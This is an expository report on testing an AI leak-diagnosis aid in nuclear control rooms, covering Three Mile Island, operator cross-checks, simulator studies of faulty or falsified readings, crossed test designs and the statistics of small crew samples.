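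Operators may also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players saw the final result only after a series of decisions. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Plant staff may take days to discover which pipe leaked, and by then a crew with several AI aids could have lost trust in the wrong one.

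Supporters of early testing can answer part of the objection by making the trial longer. Crews could use the aid in their regular simulator training for several months before it enters service, with errors seeded only at the end. This would let habits form under fairly normal conditions, although the crews would still know the plant was simulated.

Delayed retests would be better evidence, but they need careful planning because crews learn to be suspicious from the first test. A plant with six crews, all trained the same way, could test three before deployment and give the other three their first test after a year of use. If the second group accepts far more errors, habituation is a likely cause, though with so few crews, ordinary differences between them could produce the same result. The plant could also retest the first three crews to see whether their caution has lasted.

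Between tests, the utility can monitor crews' behaviour through the plant's records without interrupting their work. Amazu and colleagues found that some actions recorded in the process log of their simulated formaldehyde plant helped to predict whether people would respond correctly to alarms. For the leak aid, the utility could track how long crews take to act on a diagnosis and how many supporting readings they open first.

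If a crew opened five readings for each diagnosis in January and only two in July, it might have become careless or learned which two matter. The utility can't tell from the log which happened. Real leaks are too rare to provide an answer, and nobody can safely introduce wrong diagnoses in a running plant. The utility would have to bring the crew back to the simulator and test whether it still notices when the aid is wrong.

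## When the AI disagrees with instruments, alarms, procedures or colleagues

A crew can notice that an AI aid is wrong only if something else in the control room contradicts it. Operators routinely look for contradictions, but they developed their checks for instruments, and an AI can weaken some of those checks.

### How operators cross-check

The quickest check is to compare the reading with a second sensor, since important readings usually come from two or more separate channels. Related variables are often a stronger check because they depend on different equipment. If the level in a tank is rising, more water must be flowing in than out, so an operator can compare the level with the two flow readings. Operators can also change something and watch for the effect. If they open a valve and the flow reading doesn't change, either the valve or the sensor has a problem.

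Procedures prompt operators to make further checks. But Nystad (2020), who works at the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden simulator, warns in *Humans in incident response* that operators may follow the steps passively, without forming their own idea of what is wrong. Crews also check one another in short status meetings, where everyone reports what they have seen and the crew agrees on its next goals.

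None of these checks is sure to be independent of the AI aid. The aid may read the same sensors as the gauges, it may have opened the procedure, and it may already have convinced the colleague the operator asks for a second opinion.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island shows how a trained crew can trust the wrong source when sources disagree. The plant's pressurizer was a tank of water and steam that kept the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure not to boil. A valve on top of it opened as it should when the pressure rose but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the crew relied on an indicator light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications.

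| Indication | What the crew concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Relief-valve light | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the signal to close had gone out |
| High temperature in the tailpipe, which carries away whatever the valve releases | The heat came from an older leak and the valve's brief opening | Steam and water were still escaping |
| High water level in the pressurizer | The cooling system had plenty of water, perhaps too much | Steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the pressurizer while the system as a whole was losing it |

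The tailpipe temperature should have been the crew's best clue. Plant procedures required operators to close a backup valve, called the block valve, once the pipe passed 130°F. But a leak had kept the pipe hotter than that for weeks, nobody had closed the valve, and the crew had come to see a high reading as normal.

The crew's reliance on the water level did the most damage. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to watch the level closely because a high enough level was supposed to mean that there was enough water. The crew feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core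 would not have been damaged if they had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The falling pressure didn't fit, because a system that is filling up should not lose pressure. The same combination of rising level and falling pressure had occurred in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant from the same manufacturer, when a relief valve stuck open and operators interfered with the injection. That reactor was at only 9% power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at another utility analysed the combination more than a year before Three Mile Island and sent his work to the manufacturer and the NRC, but neither warned the plants.

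The control room also did not help the crew tell good evidence from bad. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that cooling water would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. An AI aid trained on the expert opinion of the time might have made the same error as the crew, giving the water level as much weight as they did.

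### Why agreement can mislead

At Three Mile Island, the indicator light and the water level reading seemed to support each other. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if they could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the odds of a leak are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the instruments. A sensor indicates a leak in 90% of cases where there is one and 10% of cases where there isn't, so a positive reading multiplies the odds by nine. An AI aid with the same error rates then also reports a leak:

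| Evidence | Odds of a leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The sensor indicates a leak | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| The sensor and an independent AI both indicate a leak | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| The sensor indicates a leak and the AI only repeats it | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| The sensor indicates a leak and an independent AI finds none | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The crew sees the same two warnings whether the probability is 45% or 8%. Most real aids would fall between these cases because they combine the suspect sensor with others. If the aid repeats the sensor half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. The probability is then 14%, much closer to the 8% for an aid that adds nothing.

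Disagreement is also less useful when the sources overlap. If a sensor warns of a leak and an independent AI finds none, the AI's finding cancels the warning. But if the AI reads only that sensor, the crew learns something about the AI and nothing new about the plant.

The relief-valve light is an extreme case. It showed only that the signal to close had been sent, which happens whether or not the valve then sticks, so it did not change the odds that the valve was stuck open. The tailpipe temperature was almost as uninformative, because weeks of leakage would have kept the pipe hot either way. The crew did not need to calculate these odds, but they did need to know what the light was wired to.

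Developers can give crews similar information about an AI by removing one sensor at a time, rerunning the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If the leak-diagnosis aid drops its pipe-leak diagnosis when developers remove the radiation monitors, that diagnosis does not independently confirm the monitors' readings, and the screen should make this clear. A supervisor who agrees with the aid after reading its screen may not be providing independent confirmation either, because that agreement may rest on the same frozen monitors.

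### What the NRC found about faulty readings

NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, December 2025) reviews experiments, standards and plant events, and updates a 2010 report. It uses "degraded" to cover everything from a slight loss of function to complete failure. Its most relevant evidence comes from a Halden study of two crews in a full simulator.

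Each crew worked through five accident scenarios, including a broken steam generator tube. All the instruments worked in one scenario, while the other four had missing or incorrect readings, two at a medium level and two at a high level. The crews detected the bad readings in most scenarios but not all. They usually succeeded when someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew and they checked it against other indicators. Sometimes they noticed that a reading had not responded to something they had just done.

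When the crews missed a bad reading, they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure. Even when they found the problem, they were confused at first and took longer to deal with the event. Instrument failures also led them to use the wrong procedures. Operators trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when they were missing, which supports the idea that an aid should show nothing when its answer is uncertain. Because only two crews took part, the researchers analysed the results qualitatively, so the study is better evidence of how crews catch bad readings than of how often they do.

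The NRC also explains how a calculated reading can hide a faulty sensor. Suppose a tank has sensors for its level and for the flow out, and the computer calculates the flow in from them. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the display shows a rising level and more water flowing in than out. These readings are consistent, so operators, who learn to "trust their instrumentation", have little reason to suspect the sensor. If the tank also has a sensor for the flow in, the display instead shows a rising level with equal flows, which is impossible.

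In a study described in the review, Reising and Sanderson tested this idea on 44 college students running a simulated pasteurizer. The students had to decide whether a fault was in the process or a sensor. They were right less than half the time with every combination of display and sensors except one. They did best with a graphical display and a full set of sensors, and worst with a graphical display and the smaller set. Missing sensors therefore hurt performance more when the display was graphical.

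Many AI aids would produce calculated readings, since they estimate values that nobody measures directly. The review suggests that displays should distinguish measured from calculated information, but acknowledges that this will get harder as digital plants calculate more of what operators see. The distinction would be especially useful for AI estimates, which operators could otherwise mistake for measurements.

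### When someone may have falsified the readings

NUREG/CR-7264 leaves out cyberattacks, in which an attacker can falsify several readings so that they look normal. *Uncertainty and Discomfort in the Control Room* (American Nuclear Society conference proceedings, June 2025) is an exploratory Halden simulator study of the conditions for continuing to operate a plant during an attack. Earlier trials by members of the same team give some idea of how operators react.

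In a pilot study that Nystad described in 2020, the simulated attacker took over the turbine's pressure control and froze the pressure readings to hide it. The real pressure rose until safety valves opened and the reactor shut down. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and so realised that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. Existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. However, once told that an attack was possible, the operator began to doubt other information too.

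If security staff phone the control room to report that someone may have tampered with the leak aid, the crew may start to distrust the gauges. That reaction is reasonable, but it could be harmful because those gauges would show whether the aid is right.

A later study, *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), found a milder effect. Eight operators each worked alone through four events with faults that could have been technical or malicious. They received a warning about a possible cyber incident before the last two events. Three of them then suggested that an attack might have caused faults such as a pump that wouldn't start. The warning made no significant difference to how operators rated their workload, confidence or understanding, but eight people are too few to rule out a difference. In interviews, operators from Sweden and the United States said they tried to verify suspicious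 indications and assumed a technical failure first.

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a test closer to Three Mile Island. Two operators faced two kinds of leak, one through a relief valve stuck open and the other through two valves that opened when they should not have. They faced each leak once with true readings and twice with false ones that looked normal. The core stayed cool in every run, partly because automatic safety systems acted. The operators noticed that some readings didn't match their own actions, and one event reminded them of Three Mile Island.

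This is encouraging evidence for procedures and automatic protection, but it shows little about how well crews identify false readings. The operators spent the first day trying to diagnose the faults, then went back to following the procedures. They explained that following procedures was their job and that diagnosis normally waits until the plant is stable. It may be hard for an AI to influence a crew that works this way, whether the AI is right or wrong.

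### Experiments with conflicting AI advice

Few experiments test how operators respond when an AI contradicts other sources of information in the control room. One of the oldest tests of a diagnosis aid with nuclear operators took place at Halden in 1991. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that a Japanese system using hand-written rules improved the quality of operators' diagnoses in a full-scope simulator. That average improvement does not show what operators did when the system contradicted their instruments. More recent work has not filled this gap. Cho and Lee note that there has been little discussion even of how AI diagnoses should be conveyed to operators, despite the models' strong performance.

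Findings from other fields conflict on whether AI advice changes people's decisions. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers tried an AI assistant in two traffic scenarios and mostly disagreed that its output would change their decisions. Murray, in *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, describes an experiment at the University of California, Merced, in which about two thirds of people changed their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong.

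Experience probably explains some of the difference, since seafarers know their own work and have other information to go on. But the seafarers were answering a questionnaire, while the other study recorded decisions, and the pilots in the engine-shutdown study showed how wrong people's predictions about themselves can be. A utility can't safely assume its operators will be as stubborn as the seafarers expected to be. If they are, the aid won't help much when the crew is wrong.

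### A test that crosses the AI with the instruments

A fair test has to make both kinds of source fail. In the leak example, a tube has broken in steam generator A, and the radiation monitors are the instruments that the crew would normally check first:

| | Radiation monitors right | Radiation monitors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | The monitors and the aid both point to A | The monitors are frozen at normal, but the aid names A from the water levels |
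| **AI wrong** | The monitors point to A, but the aid names B | The monitors are frozen, and the aid names a leaking pipe |

A crew that always followed the aid would succeed in two of the four events, and so would a crew that always followed the monitors. To succeed in all four, a crew has to check something else, so the water level readings for A and B must stay correct throughout. Otherwise the crew would have no fair way to find the right answer. Each crew should also face four different faults arranged in this way, because crews would soon recognise a repeated tube break.

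Testers can then vary which source the crew sees first, how prominent the aid's answer is and who questions it. Presentation can matter a good deal. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, students running a simplified plant performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted them more. The effect of order is less well understood. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, always showed the AI's recommendation after the patient information. That is a sensible design for an aid, but it meant the experiment couldn't test whether order matters.

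Two options for each of the three settings, combined with the four events, give 32 combinations. Four crews can cover a balanced half of them. In the two events where the aid and the monitors disagree, the settings would be:

| Crew | Seen first | Place of the aid's answer | Who questions the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitors | Side screen | Reactor operator |
| 2 | Aid | Main display | Reactor operator |
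| 3 | Aid | Side screen | Supervisor |
| 4 | Monitors | Main display | Supervisor |

In the two events where the aid and the monitors agree, all three of each crew's settings are reversed. Each setting then appears equally often with the aid right and wrong, and with the monitors right and wrong. But testers can't separate differences between crews from interactions between the settings, such as whether prominence matters more when the aid comes first.

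To control who raises the doubt, testers can privately ask one operator to question the aid's answer at the same minute and in the same words in each run. Because that operator is partly acting, the testers should not score that person's own diagnosis. When the aid is right, the doubt is misplaced and the crew has to overcome it. A supervisor's misplaced doubt may do more harm than a junior operator's, and it would help a utility to know whether it does before telling everyone to speak up.

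Crews 1 and 4 also provide the cases in which the AI is right and the crew starts out wrong, which test the aid's main possible benefit. These crews see the frozen monitors first and will probably settle on a leaking pipe before the aid names the broken tube. Testers should confirm this from what the crew says in its status meeting, since a crew that already suspected the broken tube had no mistake to correct.

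Each crew also needs two events without the AI, one with working monitors and one with frozen ones. Testers should rotate the faults between aided and unaided runs and vary the order of the runs. Adams and colleagues ran the trials with true readings first, and for one of the two leaks the operators rated that run as more demanding than the runs with false readings, probably because they were still learning where the panels were. The team recommends giving crews a full day to get used to the simulator before testing.

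Four measures matter most. Testers record which sources the crew consulted after the conflict appeared, and whether any of them was independent of the faulty sensor. They time how long the crew took to resolve the conflict, from the first contradictory display to the crew's final diagnosis. If a crew never noticed the conflict, testers record that as a separate result, because a time of zero would look like a fast resolution. They also record the crew's final action, including anything the crew had to undo, and what happened to the plant. Calibration scores can help explain these results but can't replace them.

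The runs without the AI show whether it was worth having. Suppose that, with frozen monitors, crews take 12 minutes to isolate A without the AI, 8 minutes when its diagnosis is right and 17 minutes when it is wrong. If the AI is right in nine events out of ten, the average time falls to 8.9 minutes. But in the tenth event the crew misses the 15-minute limit, which it would have met without the AI.

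An AI's answer can also be partly right. The Ohio State University study argues for testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI. A mediocre aid for finding leaks might list the broken tube second, with 40% confidence, and crews could find that harder to use than an answer that is simply wrong.

### Which source should prevail

A utility could try to settle these conflicts in advance with a rule. Every simple rule has a cost:

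| Rule | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments prevail over the AI | It is quick and stops most AI errors | The crew ignores the aid when a sensor has failed |
| The procedure prevails | The crew can act before it has a diagnosis | Bad readings may have led the crew to the wrong procedure |
| The majority of sources prevails | No single source can mislead the crew | Several sources may be copies of one sensor |
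| The supervisor decides | The argument ends | One person's mistake is enough |
| The most cautious action prevails | Nobody has to know which source is right | The plant may shut down needlessly, and the cautious action may not be obvious |

Trusting the instruments over the AI is the natural default and would work well on most days, but as a fixed rule it would work badly in an accident that damages sensors, when operators most need help. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the instruments are wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the instruments are right in 84% of conflicts. After an accident has damaged sensors, the instruments might be wrong 20% of the time. If the AI doesn't rely on those sensors and is still wrong only 5% of the time, the instruments are right in just 17% of conflicts.

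Crews seem inclined to put the procedure first even without a rule about AI. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) revisits a 2014 Halden study with two scenarios in which crews had to go beyond the procedures to get the best result. With some exceptions, the crews put strict adherence to the procedures first. This habit protects them from a persuasive but wrong AI, although it does not help if a faulty reading has already sent them to the wrong page, as happened to crews in the study that the NRC reviewed.

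It is hard to write a rule that requires caution, because actions that seem cautious can be unsafe. The crew at Three Mile Island thought that cutting the coolant injection was cautious. If the AI aid and the monitors disagree about which steam generator is leaking, isolating both might also seem cautious, but the reactor normally needs at least one of them to remove its heat.

A better rule would depend on the action as well as the source. The aid could prompt a check at any time, and crews could start protective equipment based on a single source. To stop or reduce that equipment, they would need a second reading that shares no sensor with the first and does not come from the AI. At Three Mile Island, the high water level alone would not have justified cutting the injection, and the falling pressure would have counted against it.

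Even this rule has a drawback when a steam generator tube breaks. The injected water keeps up the pressure that drives the leak, so the crew eventually has to reduce the injection. If finding the second reading takes five minutes, water keeps flowing into steam generator A during that time. The utility would have to include that delay in its time limits and run the crossed test with crews who have trained on the rule.

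## What a few crews in a simulator can prove

Testing an AI aid's presence and absence with both working and faulty instruments takes at least four crews, and many plants can spare only a few more than that. The utility then has to judge how far the results apply to crews it didn't test and events it didn't simulate.

In the framework behind the NRC's whole-system test, O'Hara and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a theory but never prove it. Crew trials likewise can't prove that a control room will always work. A design passes when testers have tried seriously to make it fail and couldn't, so a pass after easy scenarios means little.

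### Four kinds of validity

The 1997 framework divides the question into four kinds of validity, each of which guards against a different way for a test to mislead:

| Kind of validity | What testers must establish | How a test of the leak aid could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulator, crews and events match the real ones | Only the most senior operators take part |
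| Performance representation | The measures and limits cover what matters for safety | Testers record only whether steam generator A overfills |
| Test design | Nothing in the way they ran the trials explains the results | The most experienced crews get all the hard events |
| Statistical conclusion | The results support a claim about performance beyond the trials | Crews finish seconds inside the limit, and testers assume that others would too |

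In system representation, testers can copy the control room and plant model almost exactly, because these stay the same between trials, but can only sample the crews and events. A perfect replica of the control room therefore cannot make up for a sample of five unusual crews.

Performance representation matters because skilled operators can compensate for a bad design. The plant may stay within its limits while the crew is close to being overwhelmed, and plant measures alone would not show this.

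Poor test design can also hide a weakness. If only experienced crews face the hard events, the test won't show whether newer crews can cope with them. In any simulator session, testers can't keep operators from knowing that something rare is about to happen. Operators therefore look for it, and they may check an AI aid's diagnoses more carefully than they would on a quiet night shift.

For statistical conclusions, O'Hara and colleagues say that testers should assume performance is unacceptable until the results show otherwise. If testers assumed it was acceptable, a small and careless test would help the design pass, because it would be unlikely to detect a problem.

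### How many runs are enough

Suppose five crews each complete eight scenarios, and all 40 runs meet their limits. If the runs are independent, the formula used earlier for component tests gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, on the failure rate.

But runs by the same crew are not independent. A crew with a hesitant supervisor may struggle in several scenarios, and a very good crew may succeed in all of them. Statisticians describe this with a within-crew correlation. At zero, a crew's result in one scenario gives no information about its other results. At one, each crew passes everything or fails everything. A common correction reduces the number of runs to an effective number:

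n = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of runs, m is the number per crew and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the 40 runs are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 13, independent runs, and the upper bound rises to about 21%.

| Runs, all without failure | Bound if runs are independent | Bound if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 crews, 8 scenarios each | 7% | 21% |
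| 5 crews, 16 scenarios each | 4% | 19% |
| 10 crews, 4 scenarios each | 7% | 13% |
| 20 crews, 2 scenarios each | 7% | 9% |

Testing extra crews gives much stronger evidence than running extra scenarios with the same crews. The exact figures are less certain, because the correction is an approximation. The beta-binomial, another standard model of the same correlation, gives about 15% instead of 21% for the first row. Testers also have to assume a value for the correlation, because 40 passes don't show whether failures cluster within crews.

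These bounds apply to the average across all the scenarios, and any single dangerous event is tested in far fewer runs. In the earlier example, all three crews isolated the leaking steam generator in time, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that event. Five successes out of five would still be compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

Testers would need 299 independent runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 100. For one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs, which would take more than eight years at the Finnish validation's pace of one trial a day. The right target depends on how often the event occurs and what else protects the plant, but crew trials can't show even a rate below one in 100 at a reasonable cost.

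The formulas also assume that testers chose crews and scenarios at random. *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms* (Boring and Lau, 2015) notes that validations rarely meet this condition strictly, and that no formal method can determine what share of all possible scenarios a given set covers. Testers usually pick hard events on purpose, which should make failures more common than in ordinary service, but willing and well-prepared crews should fail less often. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out, so a utility shouldn't present the 7% as an estimate of how often its crews will fail.

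The field has not agreed on how much testing is enough. O'Hara listed this question among the open problems in a talk to a 2015 expert workshop. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) included the talk in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). According to O'Hara, the NRC had updated its criteria periodically since 1997, but nobody had done further research to support them.

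### What a small test can still do

Testing five crews is a good way to find common design faults, which are usually the most urgent to fix, but a poor way to measure rare failures. If a display would confuse half of all crews, the chance that it confuses at least one of the five is 97%. If it would confuse only one crew in 20, the chance is 23%.

Testers are much more likely to expose a weakness if they choose events near the limits of what the crew and equipment can handle. O'Hara's talk calls this edge-centred testing, which concentrates on the most demanding decisions. For the leak aid, testers might make the leak grow just fast enough that a crew which waits for the aid's output to change will run out of time. The failure rate in such a test would be far from typical.

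Measuring the margin gives more information than counting passes. The three crews in the earlier example isolated steam generator A at 9, 11 and 14 minutes, within a limit of 15. If times vary between crews roughly along a bell curve, testers can calculate a time that the next crew has a 95% chance of beating:

T = x̄ + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the average time, s is the standard deviation, n is the number of crews, and t is a multiplier that is large for small samples. For three crews, t is 2.92, so T is 11.3 + 2.92 × 2.5 × 1.15, or about 20 minutes. All three crews passed, but the results do not give 95% confidence that a fourth would.

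If five crews instead took 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 minutes, the multiplier falls to 2.13 and T is about 10 minutes, well inside the limit. This is a much stronger result than five passes out of five, although five times are too few to confirm that the times follow a bell curve. One crew that follows a wrong diagnosis to the end could take far longer than the curve predicts. Testers should therefore calculate separate margins for events in which the aid is right and events in which it is wrong.

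### Who counts as representative

Licensed operators from the plant are the obvious participants, but a licence alone doesn't make a crew representative. O'Hara and colleagues want the sample to vary in any characteristic that could affect performance, and experience is their main example. A good sample for the leak aid would include crews with recently licensed operators and crews who have worked together for years.

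Using volunteers is especially risky when testing an AI aid, because they may like the technology or hope to show that it doesn't work. The established method excludes anyone who helped with the design, but other enthusiasts may have learned the aid's weak points too. For instance, a volunteer who knows that it depends on the radiation monitors may check the water levels as soon as the monitors freeze. Assigning whole crews from the shift rota would avoid most of this bias.

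A sample can also go out of date. The 1997 framework warns that results may stop applying if the operators change, for example because the plant revises its entry qualifications. A similar problem arises when a design moves between countries. O'Hara's talk describes a standard control room that passes validation in the United States and is then built in Korea, where crews may work differently. A supplier that tests a leak aid with crews at one utility and sells it to ten would have to show that crews at the other nine divide up the work and use their procedures in much the same way.

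### Students in place of operators

Because licensed operators are scarce, the NRC has studied whether students can stand in for them. It works with the University of Central Florida on the Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how students played reactor operators in a simplified digital control room. Students lack the knowledge to work out what is wrong with a plant, so the researchers limited them to three tasks that need rules and practised skills: checking instruments, watching for changes and carrying out instructions.

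Watching for changes produced the highest workload in every session, whatever the display or operator role. *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments from the programme and reports that the method placed comparable mental demands on students and experts. It concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. The NRC team then ran a fourth experiment with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and the results supported the earlier findings.

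An NRC re-analysis published in 2025 found two more similarities. Both groups rated their workload lower than their physiological measurements suggested, and both needed more than one attempt at some actions. The first result is a reason for caution about workload questionnaires in any validation, although physiological measurements are also imperfect.

The method is called "equal but different" because students receive simplified versions of the experts' tasks. Comparable workload shows that the researchers simplified the tasks by about the right amount, but not that students would do as well as operators on the real tasks or could replace them. The experiments also leave out diagnosis, the task that a leak aid changes most.

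Another difference is that a member of the research team played the supervisor in these studies, partly because real operators can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. A validation has to include that variety, because one of those ways may go badly when the aid is wrong.

Within these limits, the method can answer useful design questions. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues used the facility to compare automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that proceeds unless the operator objects. People sometimes responded faster with the second kind, but in some scenarios they also felt more time pressure and higher workload, especially on simpler tasks. Designers of an AI aid would want to know this long before they test it with a licensed crew.

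### Evidence gathered in stages

Many specialists would spread the testing over the whole development of a control room. NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) defines this approach as a series of validation activities, each with its own objectives, methods and results, that together support a judgement about the system. Its example has four stages, which could apply to the leak aid as follows:

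| Stage | Possible test of the leak aid |
|---|---|
| Concept | Operators talk through a leak with a paper mock-up, to see whether the advice would come at a useful point in the procedure |
| Subsystem | Crews use the aid on a simplified simulator, with right and wrong diagnoses |
| Integrated system | Crews handle complete events in the full-scope simulator |
| Operation | The utility monitors how crews use the aid and brings them back for retests |

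The main advantage of testing in stages is that designers find faults while they can still fix them cheaply. Stages also allow more scenarios in total and give testers practice with their measures. A final test alone can miss a fault in one part of the control room. If an alarm display is poor, for example, a crew may get the same information from other screens and pass. A separate test of the alarm display would reveal the problem.

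The NEA describes several projects that worked this way. Developers of the Korean APR1400 control room, for example, ran a series of preliminary validations from 1998 onwards and planned a final one before operation. They believed this gave them more time to solve problems and more confidence in the result.

In *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory go further, arguing that a series of evaluations during design gives more complete evidence of safety than one evaluation at the end. Boring and Lau had made much of this case two years earlier. They argued that too few crews are available for a final test to settle the question, and that a record of problems found and fixed shows that the design process works. They would accept even quick, informal tests as part of that record.

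The claim is persuasive about finding faults but weaker about showing that the finished system is safe, because the early evidence concerns earlier versions. Suppose testers complete 40 runs without failure at each of three stages. Pooling them as 120 independent runs would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 7% to 2.5%, but this is valid only if nobody changed anything that matters between stages, and the early stages are meant to prompt changes.

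Experts who reviewed a draft of the NEA's report doubted that anyone could soundly combine data across stages, as the draft had proposed. The final version proposes combining the conclusions from each stage instead. It also recognizes that a design change can make earlier results irrelevant. Designers then have to show that the earlier test was broad enough to cover the change, show that performance isn't sensitive to it, or test again. The first two options are harder for an AI aid, since retraining can alter its answers in cases that nobody meant to change.

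### Two turbine-control studies

Validation can also be graded, with less testing where less is at stake. *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes a small example. An American utility was replacing the analogue turbine controls at a nuclear plant with a digital system that plant rules did not class as safety equipment. Four operators spent about two days in a simulator and worked through 11 scenarios.

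The team kept the scenarios short by starting the simulator at the points where operators would use the new controls, rather than running a complete startup lasting several hours. Expert observers rated how well the operators met specific goals, on a scale from one to six. Operators rated their workload and situation awareness, then discussed each scenario in an interview. Two Norwegian specialists who had taken no part in the design made the final decisions about the test, with help from seven others, including utility staff and people who knew the project.

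The observers concluded that the operators could clearly achieve their objectives. They recorded no discrepancies of the highest priority but many of the second, including seven in the interface. One of the seven was that it was too easy to send a command by accidentally double-clicking the trackpad. Another was that a button for stopping the turbine was greyed out when it should always have been available. The button problem looks serious enough for the highest priority, which covered potential effects on plant availability. The study does not explain why it was graded lower.

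Two days with four operators was productive as a search for design faults but gave very weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 11 scenarios count as successes by a single crew, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 66%, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes. Braarud and colleagues call the sample "not ideal", though they considered it the minimum for such a limited upgrade. They split the operators into two pairs and repeated two scenarios to see some variation between users.

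Other weaknesses would matter more for an AI aid. The simulator could not yet produce some of the malfunctions, so the team relied more on interviews and observation. The operators had not finished their training, and they became noticeably better at finding the right screen as the test went on, so practice during the test may partly explain their later successes.

In *A graded approach to the human factors validation of turbine control system*, Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) report on similar upgrades at four Duke Energy reactors on three sites. They used the same mix of targeted scenarios, expert observation, simple ratings and interviews. The measures agreed with what the observers saw, and Duke's managers found the discrepancies identified relevant and dealt with them satisfactorily.

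This is good evidence that the approach is practical and that utilities will act on its results, but weaker evidence that it finds the important faults, because managers can judge only the faults that testers found. The two papers share four authors and may describe overlapping work, so they should not count as two independent successes.

A leak aid should not get the same light testing as the turbine controls just because it is labeled non-safety. The turbine controls did not directly affect safety systems in the tested tasks, but a leak aid's advice could. The amount of testing should depend on the worst thing a crew might do because of the aid.

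### The reply from supporters of a final test

Supporters of an independent final test can accept the benefits of early testing and still object to relying on it. O'Hara and colleagues want a separate team because designers tend to test a system against the assumptions they used to build it. If the leak aid's developers never thought of frozen radiation monitors, the case will be missing from both the training data and their test scenarios, and the aid could pass every stage. The NEA allows less independence in early tests, which is reasonable for fixing a display but makes those tests less convincing as proof.

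Repeated testing also gives a weak design more chances to pass. Suppose crews fail a difficult event 20% of the time. Three crews would all succeed in 51% of tests. If the developers make changes that don't help and run the test up to three times with new crews, the chance that all three crews succeed in at least one test rises to 88%. Running a final test with limits fixed in advance, and keeping a record of every earlier attempt, makes it harder to mistake such luck for improvement.

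Some failures appear only when the whole control room is operating. An aid that works well on a desktop may compete with alarms, procedures and telephone calls for the operators' attention.

Both sides would keep the final test. Boring and Lau call it "the culmination of earlier HFE [human factors engineering] efforts, not a substitute for them", and the NEA includes it as one of the stages. They disagree about how much the earlier results should count, which matters in practice because crews are scarce. A plant with six crews that uses four of them in early trials has only two left who haven't seen the aid fail. It could save more crews for the final test by using students to compare displays, and former operators or crews from another plant to try out the scenarios. Its own crews would then use the finished aid in the final test, on events they had never practised.
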